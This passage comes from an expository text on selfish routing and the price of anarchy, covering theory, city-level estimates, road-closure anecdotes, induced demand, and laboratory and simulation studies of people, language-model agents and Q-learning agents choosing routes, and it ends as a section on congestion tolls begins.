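The three roads between two towns, which take 10 + a/100, 20 + b/200 and 30 minutes, show the usual pattern.

| Drivers | Average minutes at equilibrium | Average minutes at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
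|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 18.3 | 1.09 |
| 2,000 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 1.04 |
| 4,000 | 30 | 26.3 | 1.14 |
| 8,000 | 30 | 28.1 | 1.07 |
| 40,000 | 30 | 29.6 | 1.01 |

With 500 drivers, everyone takes the first road, and a planner would send them all there too. Above 4,000 drivers, each additional driver takes the detour with or without a planner. Better routing therefore saves the same 15,000 minutes at any higher number of drivers, and this saving becomes a smaller share of total travel time as traffic grows.

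Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, prove that the ratio tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic whenever the travel-time curves are polynomials, as the Bureau of Public Roads curve is. This holds for any network layout and any number of origins and destinations. If every trip has a single quickest route on empty roads, the ratio is exactly 1 until demand reaches a certain level. With straight-line curves, for any level of demand, some network reaches the 4/3 limit, but no network stays at that limit as its own demand keeps growing.

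The loss is greatest between light and heavy traffic, roughly where traffic causes as much of the travel time as distance does. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) explains this for straight-line travel-time curves by comparing two sums. The equilibrium minimises Beckmann's potential, which adds up ax²/2 + bx over all roads, while the optimum minimises the sum of ax² + bx. In light traffic the bx terms dominate both sums, so both give the same traffic pattern. In heavy traffic the squared terms dominate, and the patterns again match because halving all of those terms doesn't change which pattern is best.

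The result can fail for more unusual curves. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct three parallel roads whose travel times all grow roughly like x². One takes exactly x², and the other two take x² multiplied by 1 + ½ sin(log x) and by 1 + ½ cos(log x). The sine and cosine terms repeat without fading each time traffic grows about 535-fold, and the ratio stays above 1 at every level of demand. These curves are unrealistic for roads, but they show that smooth, steadily steepening curves aren't enough to guarantee the result.

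Wu, Möhring and Xu (2018), in *Selfishness need not be bad*, extend the heavy-traffic result for polynomials to demand that grows in any way, even if it grows much faster for some trips than for others. They also report that if every road follows the Bureau's curve, the ratio's excess over 1 has an upper limit inversely proportional to the fourth power of demand, so doubling demand cuts that limit to a sixteenth. They conclude that selfish routing is not the main cause of congestion when demand is high, and that route guidance could then save little.

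That conclusion holds in the model, but the limit involves more traffic than real roads may be able to carry. With the Bureau's usual constants, delay equals the driving time on an empty road only when traffic reaches 1.6 times capacity, and the heavy-traffic pattern appears only when delay makes up most of the travel time. At such loads, a static curve predicts queues poorly. A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean that a city has good roads. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, point out that traffic can get so bad that people might as well walk, and the ratio would still be close to 1.

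On a standard test network named after Sioux Falls, South Dakota, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues find a ratio of exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, higher values in between, and 1.005 at 360,000 trips an hour, which they give as the median demand. Sioux Falls had only about 70,000 inhabitants in 1970, so these figures describe the test problem, not the town.

### Where the ratio peaks

In the three-road example, the ratio peaks at 1,000 and 4,000 drivers, where the second road and then the detour come into use. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) proves that in any network with one origin, one destination and straight-line curves, the ratio is highest at a demand where the set of quickest routes changes. From one such demand to the next, the ratio rises, falls, or falls and then rises, as it does between 1,000 and 4,000 drivers. There are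 finitely many such demands, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For other curves, there may be infinitely many.

A city's demand is a list of numbers, one for each pair of origin and destination. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, treat each possible list as a point in a space with one dimension per pair, or 528 dimensions for the Sioux Falls network. When travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, this space divides into regions within which drivers use the same set of routes. The highest ratio in any region lies on its border. They also find that the borders for selfish drivers lie at twice the demand of the borders for a planner. In the example, a planner would start to use the second road at 500 drivers and the detour at 2,000, while selfish drivers start to use them at 1,000 and 4,000.

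An analyst who runs a model only at round levels of demand can therefore miss the peak, and should also run it at the levels where new routes come into use. Scaling all trips up by the same percentage isn't enough either, because two forecasts with the same total traffic can give different ratios if one puts the growth in the northern suburbs and the other in the south.

### Boston, London and New York

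Youn and colleagues calculated the ratio for one trip in each of three cities. They took the main roads, with their lengths and numbers of lanes, from Google Maps. They assumed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour in Boston and a capacity of about 2,000 vehicles an hour for each lane. For travel times, they used the Bureau's formula with constants of 0.2 and 10 instead of 0.15 and 4, so delay rises very steeply near capacity.

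| Trip | Junctions | Road links | Highest price of anarchy | Single closures that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston: Harvard Square to Boston Common | 88 | 246 | 1.30 | 6 |
| London: Borough to Farringdon | 82 | 217 | 1.24 | 7 |
| New York: Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 125 | 319 | 1.28 | 12 |

These ratios are the highest that Youn and colleagues found at any level of demand they tried, yet they are far below 3.51, the worst case for curves of degree 10. Boston's ratio peaks at 10,000 vehicles an hour, a flow that Youn and colleagues consider realistic. But in the model, all those vehicles are going from Harvard Square to Boston Common, with no other traffic on the roads. That flow would fill five lanes at the assumed capacity.

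A ratio of 1.30 means that trips take 30% longer than under the best routing, so drivers waste 23% of their travel time. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* (2009) reported that selfish drivers "typically" waste 30% more time, but Youn and colleagues found that figure only at the peak of a single trip.

The last column comes from closing one street at a time and recomputing the equilibrium. Between 2% and 4% of the links in each city caused Braess's paradox at the demand tested. This is better evidence than a theorem about random networks because the layouts are real. But it doesn't establish which streets a city should close, since other people need those streets for other trips, and Youn and colleagues acknowledge that a different start and end would change which closures help.

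### Estimates from measured traffic

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started from measurements. They had average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 stretches of road in eastern Massachusetts, and estimated the ratio for evening traffic in April as follows:

1. Convert the speeds into traffic flows with a standard formula.
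2. Estimate how many trips between each pair of places would produce those flows.
3. Find the travel-time curve that brings the observed flows as close as possible to an equilibrium, and adjust the trips to fit.
4. Compute the optimum for those trips, and divide the total travel time of the observed flows by the total at the optimum.

The average over the month was about 1.5 on each of three networks, which ranged from 24 to 258 links. On the middle-sized network, the daily value exceeded 2.2 on some days.

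Zhang and colleagues warn that all these figures are only estimates, because the data and the models are inaccurate. The figures may also be too high, because the observed flows don't have to match the estimated trips exactly, and any mismatch enters the ratio as if it were an effect of selfish routing. Zhang and colleagues found almost no congestion on any road on Sunday 15 April, so selfish routing should have added almost nothing to travel times that day. Yet in their calculation, the best routing still reduced travel times across the region's zones.

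More recent calculations give much smaller losses. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) compared the equilibrium with the optimum on benchmark networks for five places, including Barcelona, Berlin and eastern Massachusetts, in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*. Selfish routing added only about 1% to 4% to total travel time, which in Barcelona came to 670 vehicle-hours. Both totals come from the same model with the same trips, so measurement errors can't create a difference between them, but a wrong travel-time curve or demand table would still distort the result.

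Youn and colleagues' results may differ partly because they searched for the level of demand that was worst for a single trip, whereas a whole city combines thousands of trips that are unlikely to reach their worst points together. The very steep curve Youn and colleagues used probably contributed too.

### A ceiling for Singapore

Monnot and colleagues bounded the loss without modelling the optimum. In a national science project, 15,875 pupils in Singapore carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. The researchers divided the time of the morning trips to school by the time Google's route planner gave for the same trips in the best conditions. Even optimal routing cannot make a trip quicker than it would be on empty roads, so this ratio is an upper bound on the price of anarchy.

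The ceiling was 1.34 for all pupils, 1.18 for those on public transport and 1.86 for those in cars. Only the figure for cars bears on selfish driving, and the overall figure is lower because it includes the 57% of pupils who used public transport. A ceiling of 1.86 rules out very little. Much of the delay would remain under the best possible routing, because too many people want to travel at once.

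*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), an earlier version of the study, put the price of anarchy itself between 1.11 and 1.22. The lower figure came from comparing the recorded trips with Google's best routes in heavy traffic. It isn't a valid lower limit, because the comparison measures how far people fall short of finding the quickest route. At a perfect equilibrium everyone is already on a quickest route, so the comparison would give exactly 1 however much time selfish routing wasted. The journal version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2022), calls the comparison with empty roads a Free-flow Index and uses it as an upper limit.

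Among pupils who used the same mode of transport every day, about 94% also kept to the same route, so their habits had settled. But when Monnot and colleagues compared pupils who left the same neighbourhood for the same school within 20 minutes of each other, by similar means, those who weren't the fastest in their group took about 6 minutes longer than the one who was, on trips that averaged 29 minutes. Some of that gap is noise, since neighbours can live a few hundred metres apart, and some pupils may have preferred a cheaper route or one they could share with friends. Still, the gap suggests that a stable traffic pattern need not satisfy Wardrop's condition.

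| Study | Compares | With | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youn and colleagues | Modelled equilibrium for one trip per city | Modelled optimum | At most 1.24 to 1.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flows inferred from measured speeds | Modelled optimum | About 1.5 on average |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Modelled equilibrium for a whole network | Modelled optimum | About 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Monnot and colleagues | Recorded trips | The same trips in the best conditions | 1.34 overall, 1.86 by car |

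Nobody has observed a city at its optimum, so every estimate of the price of anarchy depends on a model. For a whole city, a loss of a few per cent seems the best supported figure, because it comes from the only comparison in which the total travel times under selfish and optimal routing both cover all trips in the same model. This figure excludes the time drivers could save by leaving earlier or later, which is the entire gain in Vickrey's bottleneck model.

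The usual ratio also treats a minute as equally valuable to everyone. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) tests that assumption on a simplified network of Zurich with 525 links and 14,178 simulated trips. The toll at which the network looks least efficient depends on how the analyst compares the time of different groups of travellers. A city can therefore have more than one defensible ratio, even with perfect data.

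### Stuttgart, 42nd Street and Seoul

Writers on Braess's paradox often cite three real road closures as examples. In the oldest, new roads in the centre of Stuttgart supposedly brought no improvement until the city closed one of them. Later authors trace the story to a 1969 book on graph theory by W. Knödel, whose seminar had prompted Braess's work two years earlier. The story therefore comes from someone close to the theory rather than from a traffic survey.

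New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day on 22 April 1990. That December, a *New York Times* article by Gina Kolata, "What if They Closed 42d Street and Nobody Noticed?", reported that traffic had improved. But the closure lasted only one day, a Sunday, and drivers who expected a jam had a good reason to stay away.

Seoul began to demolish the Cheonggyecheon motorway in 2003 and replaced it with a park along a stream. Scientific American reported that traffic flow then improved, and quoted Anna Nagurney, who likened the case to "an inverse of Braess's paradox". The article gives no traffic counts or travel times. Seoul also reorganised its bus network in 2004, so a simple before-and-after comparison of traffic would mix the effects of the two changes.

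Youn and colleagues call the earlier evidence "sketchy", citing Knödel's book and Kolata's article. That description is still fair with the Seoul report included, because none of these accounts shows whether drivers found better routes or made fewer trips.

The difference matters because, if Braess's paradox is at work, there should be at least as many trips after the closure as before. In the earlier version of Braess's network with variable demand, closing the link shortens the trip from 70 minutes to 65 and raises the number of travellers from 3,500 to 4,000.

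Closing one of two identical roads gives a comparison without the paradox. Each road takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x drivers use it, and 5,000 − 100t people travel when the trip takes t minutes. With both roads open, 2,667 people travel and the trip takes 23.3 minutes. With one closed, 2,000 people travel and the trip takes 30 minutes. If all 2,667 had still travelled, it would have taken 36.7 minutes.

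Disappearing trips can thus explain why a predicted jam never came. They can't explain a quicker journey in this example, because people gave up the trip only when it got slower and would return if it became quicker than before. In a city, however, drivers who relied on the closed road may stop driving, which leaves more room on streets that others use. Average speed can then rise even though the closure has harmed the people who used the road.

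| Explanation for better traffic after a closure | Car trips | Time for the same journey |
|---|---|---|
| Braess's paradox | As many as before, or more | Shorter |
| People who relied on the road stop driving | Fewer | Longer for them, possibly shorter for others |
| Public transport improves at the same time | Probably fewer | Possibly shorter |
| The closure falls on a quiet day | Fewer | Shorter |

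A report that traffic "flowed better" is consistent with every explanation in the table. To tell them apart, a study would need trip counts and travel times for each origin and destination, measured on comparable days and over a long enough period for drivers to settle into their routes.

### How induced demand differs from the paradox

Induced demand is the opposite of disappearing trips. New capacity makes driving quicker, which attracts trips that people would not otherwise have made. This is a common reason why a new road fails to relieve congestion, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for Braess's paradox. Using data from US metropolitan areas for 1980, 1990 and 2000, Duranton and Turner found that driving rises in proportion to highway capacity.

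Matthew Turner adds in Resources that the new traffic appears in less than ten years and is mostly extra driving by people who already live in the city. Some also comes from lorries, since 10% more interstate highway brings about 20% more lorry traffic, and from people moving to cities with plenty of roads. New roads don't seem to take much traffic away from old ones.

That last finding helps separate induced demand from the effects of changing routes. In the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, the roads that drivers leave should become emptier, and Braess's paradox can occur without new trips. Turner's data mostly show additional driving, but they cover whole metropolitan areas, so they can't rule out that a particular new road slowed the people who used it.

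Induced demand can cancel the time a new road saves, but it doesn't normally make journeys slower than before, because people who started driving when it became quicker would stop if journeys became that slow. The main exception is the Downs–Thomson paradox, in which the new drivers leave public transport and its service gets worse.

The two effects also call for different decisions. Closing a road that causes Braess's paradox saves time without making drivers worse off, but closing a road that has filled up with new trips takes those trips away from people who value them. Turner compares arguing that new roads are pointless because people use them to arguing against making shoes because people would wear every pair. A new road is worth building if its benefits exceed its cost.

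By that test, Turner finds that the time saved by an average highway expansion doesn't justify the expense. Even a small time saving leads people to drive much more, which cancels most of the saving. It was still unclear whether other benefits, such as room for a city to grow, could justify the expense. More buses don't reduce traffic either, because other drivers soon fill the space on the road, but Turner finds that better bus service has other benefits that easily justify its cost.

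## Comparing the predictions with the choices of people and software agents

When a traffic forecast for a city is wrong, the cause may be poor data as much as the theory, because nobody knows the exact travel-time curves or the demand. In a laboratory, experimenters set both and can calculate the equilibrium exactly, so any gap between the forecast and the traffic comes from how the players choose.

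### Braess's network with 18 players

In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) had groups of 18 people choose routes through Braess's network 40 times for money. A short road cost 10x points when x players used it, a long road always cost 210, and the link was free. Each round, every player received 400 points and kept what was left after the trip.

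In the equilibrium without the link, nine players take each old route, and each player pays 300 points and keeps 100. With the link, all 18 should take it, and each should pay 360 points and keep 40. As in the example with 4,000 drivers, taking the link is the best choice whatever the others do, here by at least 30 points.

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) repeats the experiment with software agents and lists the human players' average choices for comparison.

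| Route | Predicted, link closed | Observed | Predicted, link open | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First old route | 9 | 9.02 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Second old route | 9 | 8.98 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Link | – | – | 18 | 14.82 |

If the loads had stayed at these averages, players would have lost about 336 points per trip with the link open, so their losses rose by about 60% of the predicted increase from 300 to 360. The rise was smaller than predicted only because a few players kept taking routes that were worse for themselves.

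The averages cover all 40 rounds, including the early ones. Rapoport and colleagues tested whether the paradox fades as players gain experience and found that it grew stronger. With practice, the players converged on the equilibrium routes, although their earnings fell sharply. The order in which they played the two networks made no difference.

Morgan and colleagues found the same in their own experiments. Players' route changes reinforced the loss on networks based on Braess's paradox and cancelled a gain in the Pigou–Knight–Downs case. Total flows were close to equilibrium in both, with some systematic deviations.

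### Steady averages, restless players

Braess's link is an easy test for the theory because one choice is always best. Choosing between two ordinary roads is a harder test, since the better road depends on what everyone else does.

For *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues ran twelve sessions in Bonn. In each session, 18 players, most of them students, chose between a main road and a side road over 200 rounds. The main road took 6 + 2n units of time with n players on it, and the side road took 12 + 3n. At equilibrium, 12 players use the main road and 6 use the side road, and everyone needs 30 units.

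On average, 5.98 players used the side road in the six sessions where players learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they also learned the time on the other road. Both averages were very close to the prediction, but no session settled down. The number of players on the side road had a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9, and four or five of the 18 players still changed roads in a typical round.

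Random choice does not explain this well either. If all players randomised in the same way, each would take the main road with a probability of 0.68, and nearly eight players would change roads each round. That is 72% more than Selten and colleagues observed, although their players never settled into a fixed arrangement.

This may be because a player who leaves the main road at equilibrium needs 33 units instead of 30, and one who leaves the side road needs 32, so a mistake makes little difference. The game also doesn't determine which six people should take the side road. In the network with the link, by contrast, the wrong route was at least 30 points worse, and the best route was the same for everyone.

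We can work out what the restlessness cost. With n players on the side road, total travel time is

5n² − 66n + 756.

For a given average load, fluctuations add five times the variance of n to the average total travel time. A standard deviation of 1.78, as in the sessions with less information, adds about 16 units per round, or 0.9 per player on a 30-unit trip. This increase is only 3% because both roads slow down gradually. Fluctuations of the same size could add far more time on a road with a capacity threshold.

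The experiment is a poor test of how much time selfish choice wastes, since the best possible split, 11 and 7, saves just one unit in 540. In every session, players who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Telling players the time on both roads made the load slightly steadier and raised earnings, perhaps because they no longer had to try the other road to learn its travel time.

### What learning models explain

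Selten and colleagues noticed two opposite ways of reacting to the previous trip. A direct responder leaves a road after a slow trip and stays after a quick one. A contrary responder does the opposite, expecting a quick road to attract a crowd the next day. By their measure, 44% of the players were clearly direct, 14% were clearly contrary, and the other 42% were in between.

They then simulated the game with a payoff-sum model, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each simulated player has four strategies: take the main road, take the side road, respond directly, or respond contrarily. The model works as follows:

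1. Each strategy starts with a number called its propensity.
2. In each round, the player picks a strategy at random, with a probability proportional to its propensity.
3. The player adds the payoff from that round to the propensity of the strategy used. If the payoff is negative, its size goes to the other strategies instead.

The simulations reproduced the main statistical results. In the model, average loads stay near equilibrium even though individual players keep switching roads. Strategies that lead to crowded roads earn less, so players use them less often, which moves the average load towards equilibrium. Near equilibrium, both roads pay about the same, so players have little incentive to settle on one. Simulated players also learn more slowly as their payoffs accumulate. If two strategies have propensities of 500 each, a payoff of 16 to one of them raises the chance of using it from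 50% to only 50.8%.

Morgan and colleagues likewise found that a simple reinforcement model accounts for the general pattern of deviations in their experiments. Simulated players in such models don't need to know the travel-time curves or reason about other people, which makes the models plausible for commuters. But Selten and colleagues built the direct and contrary responses into their simulated players, so their model may explain how often people use these responses, but not where they come from.

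### Fifty language-model agents and one sentence

When people respond in opposite ways, the effects partly cancel out, but copies of one program may respond too similarly for this to happen. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 agents based on the language model GPT-5.4-mini. Every simulated morning, the researchers sent the model a separate request for each agent. Each request contained the rules, the agent's trips on the last five days, a traffic message and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. The model answered with a route and a one-sentence reason.

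The two roads are identical. Each takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes when n agents use it, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. If a share p of the agents is on one road, the average trip takes

60 + 160(p − ½)²

minutes. The researchers compared four messages, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

| Daily message | Average minutes | Agents changing roads each day | What the traffic did |
|---|---|---|---|
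| None | 96 | 99% | Nearly everyone swung from one road to the other |
| Yesterday's time on both roads | 71 | 66% | Smaller swings |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% | Stayed fairly near balance |
| The same tip with a warning | 95 | 7% | About 96% stayed on one road |

The warning, a single sentence, was that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested. Adding the warning raised the average trip from 64 minutes to 95. All ten groups got stuck this way, and none recovered when the researchers continued the runs to round 100.

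This jam is not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes, but would need only 26.4 if it alone switched, saving about 69 minutes. The only equilibrium of the game with settled choices is 25 agents on each road, which is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. The warned agents still took 58% longer than the optimum. A bound on the price of anarchy does not apply to such a case. The bounds for drivers who learn to avoid regret do not apply either, because an agent could have saved over an hour a day by staying on the other road.

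Each morning the message named the nearly empty road and predicted a rush to it, but the rush never came because all the agents had received the same forecast. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, and more than half mentioned the agent's own slow trips. Ezaki and colleagues caution that these stated reasons don't reveal how the model arrives at a choice. After a slow day, agents in smaller groups of 20 changed roads only 3% of the time, while the few that had a quick trip on the empty road went straight back to the crowded one.

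In Selten's terms, the warning had turned nearly the whole group into contrary responders, who choose the road that was more crowded the day before. Without any message, the group behaved like direct responders, who switch to whichever road was less crowded. In one run without a message, the agents split randomly 21 to 29 on the first day and 29 to 21 on the second. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, almost all of the others stayed, and the split became 2 to 48. Rosenthal's one-at-a-time switching rules out this kind of endless swinging.

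If identical responses cause the trouble, mixing two kinds should help. Ezaki and colleagues gave some agents the tip with the warning and the rest only yesterday's travel times. About 70% of the agents that saw travel times normally chose the less crowded road, compared with 4% of those that saw the warning. If both groups kept to these habits, half of all agents would choose the less crowded road when the warned share w satisfies

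0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.5,

which gives w ≈ 0.3. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. The best result came close to the predicted share, although the loads still varied more than the calculation implies.

The jam also depended on the message continuing. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times after 30 rounds, nearly all the agents moved to the empty road at once and jammed that instead. After several more days, the average trip fell to about 70 minutes. Because the researchers replaced the whole message, the result doesn't show what removing only the one sentence would have done.

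### Other models

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and with settings that let a model reason at length before answering. A group counts as frozen here if the load is very uneven, few agents change roads, and the same road stays busier for at least ten rounds.

| Model | Minutes with the tip | Minutes with the warning added | Groups frozen by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
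| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 64.4 | 94.8 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.7 | 88.8 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.6 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 |

The warning made agents using all three companies' models more likely to avoid the less crowded road, except where they already almost always avoided it. Claude Haiku and Gemini look less sensitive partly because they did badly with the tip alone. Fifty agents that tossed coins would have averaged 60.8 minutes.

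More reasoning didn't reliably prevent the freeze. It did in GPT-5.4-mini, but GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, froze at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Nobody could have predicted this from Luna's results without reasoning, so testing one version is of little help in predicting how the next will behave.

The results also depended on how the warning was worded. One paraphrase froze GPT-5.4-mini as before, while another produced a milder jam of 83 minutes. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another. The experiment therefore shows that a shared forecast can cause a lasting jam, but not how often this would happen among agents that people actually use.

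### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus that depended on each player's own travel time. The six groups that saw the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes. The six that saw the tip and the warning averaged 61.8 minutes, about the same as the 62.0 minutes that a group of this size would average by tossing coins.

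Individual players had habits rather than choosing at random. Some took the recommended road nearly every day, others nearly always avoided it, and most behaved the same way in both halves of the game. Of the 119 people in the warned groups who answered a questionnaire, 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, while 47 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. These opposite habits probably helped keep the roads balanced, although the experiment didn't isolate their effect. The instructions for people, unlike those for the software agents, didn't ask them to consider other drivers' reactions, so the two tasks differed slightly.

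Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4-mini agents. They knew that some players were automated, but not how many. Everyone received the tip and the warning.

| Agents among the 20 players | Average minutes, people | Average minutes, agents | Average minutes, everyone | People choosing the less crowded road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
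| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 | – |

With five agents, the people evened out the loads and nobody suffered. With 15, there were too few people to do this. If all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, which is close to what happened. The people had nothing to gain by switching roads, but any single agent could have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44.

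The overall average of 71 minutes doesn't show this gap. If the agents had been driving on behalf of clients, those clients would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as the people who chose for themselves. The people didn't need to know how many of the players were automated to benefit. Those in groups with five agents guessed 63% on average, when the true figure was 25%, and those in groups with 15 guessed 69%. They may have learned from experience which road was quick.

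In all eight sets of groups that the researchers compared, the loads became more uneven as the number of agents increased. The difference is statistically clear if the sets are independent, but some of them shared recruitment sessions, and groups that needed more people filled up first. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

### How much the agents know about the past

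Language models have no memory of earlier rounds unless the prompt supplies it, so the researcher has to decide what to tell them. To test how much this matters, Goodyear and colleagues ran Rapoport's experiment with 18 agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and varied three things. The agents saw either the full transcript of earlier rounds, including their own replies, or a short summary. They learned either their payoff or their regret, meaning how much more the best route would have paid in that round. They also saw either everyone's choices or only their own.

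| Information given to each agent | Average number on the link, full transcript | Average number on the link, summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own choices | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own choices | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The equilibrium is 18 and the human average was 14.82. The same model in the same game can look either unable to find the best route or better at finding it than people, depending on how the researcher describes earlier rounds. Summaries and regret brought agents closer to equilibrium, while information about other players' choices generally led them away from it. Regret shows an agent when another route would have been better, so the agent has less to work out itself. Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' replies and suggest that those with full transcripts often reacted only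 to the latest round.

Because of the paradox, the groups that found the best individual route earned less than some of those that didn't.

With the link closed, the averages are misleading in another way. Agents with full transcripts averaged almost exactly nine players on each route, as the theory predicts, but they tended to switch routes together, so the quieter route carried only about 15% of them in a typical round. In a 15-to-3 split, the average player loses 340 points instead of 300. When agents received summaries instead of transcripts, the quieter route carried about 40%.

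### Agents that learn by trial and error

Engineers could also give a car or an internet router a much simpler program that learns from its own trips. In Q-learning, a standard method, an agent keeps an estimate Q of the value of each route. After a trip with result r, it updates the estimate for that route to

Q + α(r − Q),

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 only the last trip counts, and with a small α the estimate averages over many trips. The agent usually takes the route with the best estimate, but now and then it tries one at random.

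*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulated 100 Q-learning agents travelling through Braess's network 100,000 times, with a random choice on 1% of trips. A trip takes 2 units of time at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum. With some settings, the agents never settled, and travel times rose slowly towards 2, dropped suddenly, and rose again.

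Carissimo and colleagues trace the cycles to outdated estimates. An agent learns nothing about the routes it isn't using. As the link fills up, the agent's estimate for it gets worse until one of the old routes looks better based on outdated information. Many agents then leave the link at about the same time, and everyone's trip gets shorter. Through random trials, one agent after another gradually learns that the link is quicker again, and the traffic drifts back.

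The average trip over such cycles is shorter than at equilibrium. Economists call it collusion when players who learn separately all do better than at equilibrium. Unlike collusion among sellers, which harms their customers, this benefits the drivers. The agents did best with learning rates of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 and no information about the routes they had not taken. When agents also learned quickly about other routes, the cycles disappeared and trips got longer.

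But self-interested designers would not choose the cooperative settings. If all the other agents learn quickly, a single agent does better by learning slowly, at a rate of about 0.01, which averages out the noise. If the others learn slowly, it does better by learning fast. An agent also gains from information about other routes, even though everyone loses when all agents have it. Whatever learning rate the agents share, at least one designer would want to change it for their own agent, so cooperation would need an authority that sets the rates.

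The chosen travel times may also partly explain the cycles. At equilibrium in this network, the old routes take exactly as long as the link, so an agent loses nothing by switching to an old route. Rapoport's players lost at least 30 points by doing so, and they moved steadily towards the link.

In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) gave two groups of 100 Q-learning agents different starting points on a similar network. When both groups had the same learning rate, total travel time ended up between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, the faster group had shorter trips, and the gap persisted. Total travel time was about the same in both cases, so a planner who looked only at efficiency would have missed the gap.

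They found similar gaps in a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, where the equilibrium is also the optimum. With the present lines, total travel time eventually reached its equilibrium value even when learning rates were unequal. When they added a hypothetical new line, some combinations of learning rates kept the total permanently above that value.

These results seem to conflict with those of Carissimo and colleagues, in which a slow learner gained from being among fast ones. The set-ups differ because Michailidis and colleagues changed the learning rate of a whole group and gradually phased out random trials. Whether fast learning helps therefore depends on what the others do and how long they keep experimenting. Michailidis and colleagues use learning rates to represent commuters' unequal access to time and information, but they did not measure how fast real commuters learn.

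### When equilibrium is a good forecast

Equilibrium predicts average loads well when people make the same trip many times, see how long it took, and differ in how they respond. It works best where one route is clearly better, as in Rapoport's network. It predicts less well who takes which road, or the load on a particular day, because people keep switching long after the average has settled. When travel time rises gradually with traffic, this switching hardly affects the average trip time.

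The number of drivers also matters, but only if they choose independently. Suppose N drivers choose between the two roads of Ezaki's experiment, each equally likely to take either. Let ρ be the correlation between any two drivers' choices on a given day, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. From the formula for the average trip, the expected time above 60 minutes is

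40/N + 40ρ(N − 1)/N.

If drivers choose independently, the excess is 2 minutes for 20 drivers and a few seconds for 1,000. With a correlation of 0.1 between their choices, it is about 4 minutes for 1,000 drivers, and adding more drivers barely reduces it. In a large city, random differences between individual drivers' choices average out, but the effect of thousands of vehicles running the same software on the same information does not. The formula covers only daily swings, so it leaves out the added delay from a lasting preference for one road, such as the one the warning produced.

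Results for one kind of driver may not hold for another. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated a simple learning program that favours whichever road it estimates to be quicker. Reporting the previous day's times on both roads raised the program's average trip from 61 minutes to 91, while the same reports cut the language-model agents' average from 96 minutes to 71. For a fleet of software agents, it is more reliable to test the whole group with the messages it will actually receive, and to record how the load varies from day to day and how long each type of user takes.

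## Setting tolls

Players in the laboratory mostly moved towards the route that was best for them, so a planner can change the traffic pattern by changing what the routes cost. The theory of tolls shows how much to charge on each road, but not whether drivers end up better off, which depends on how the money is used.

### A toll equal to the delay a driver causes

The marginal-cost toll on a road is the delay that one more driver causes the others, x·t'(x), calculated at the load x* that the road carries at the optimum:

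τ = x*·t'(x*)

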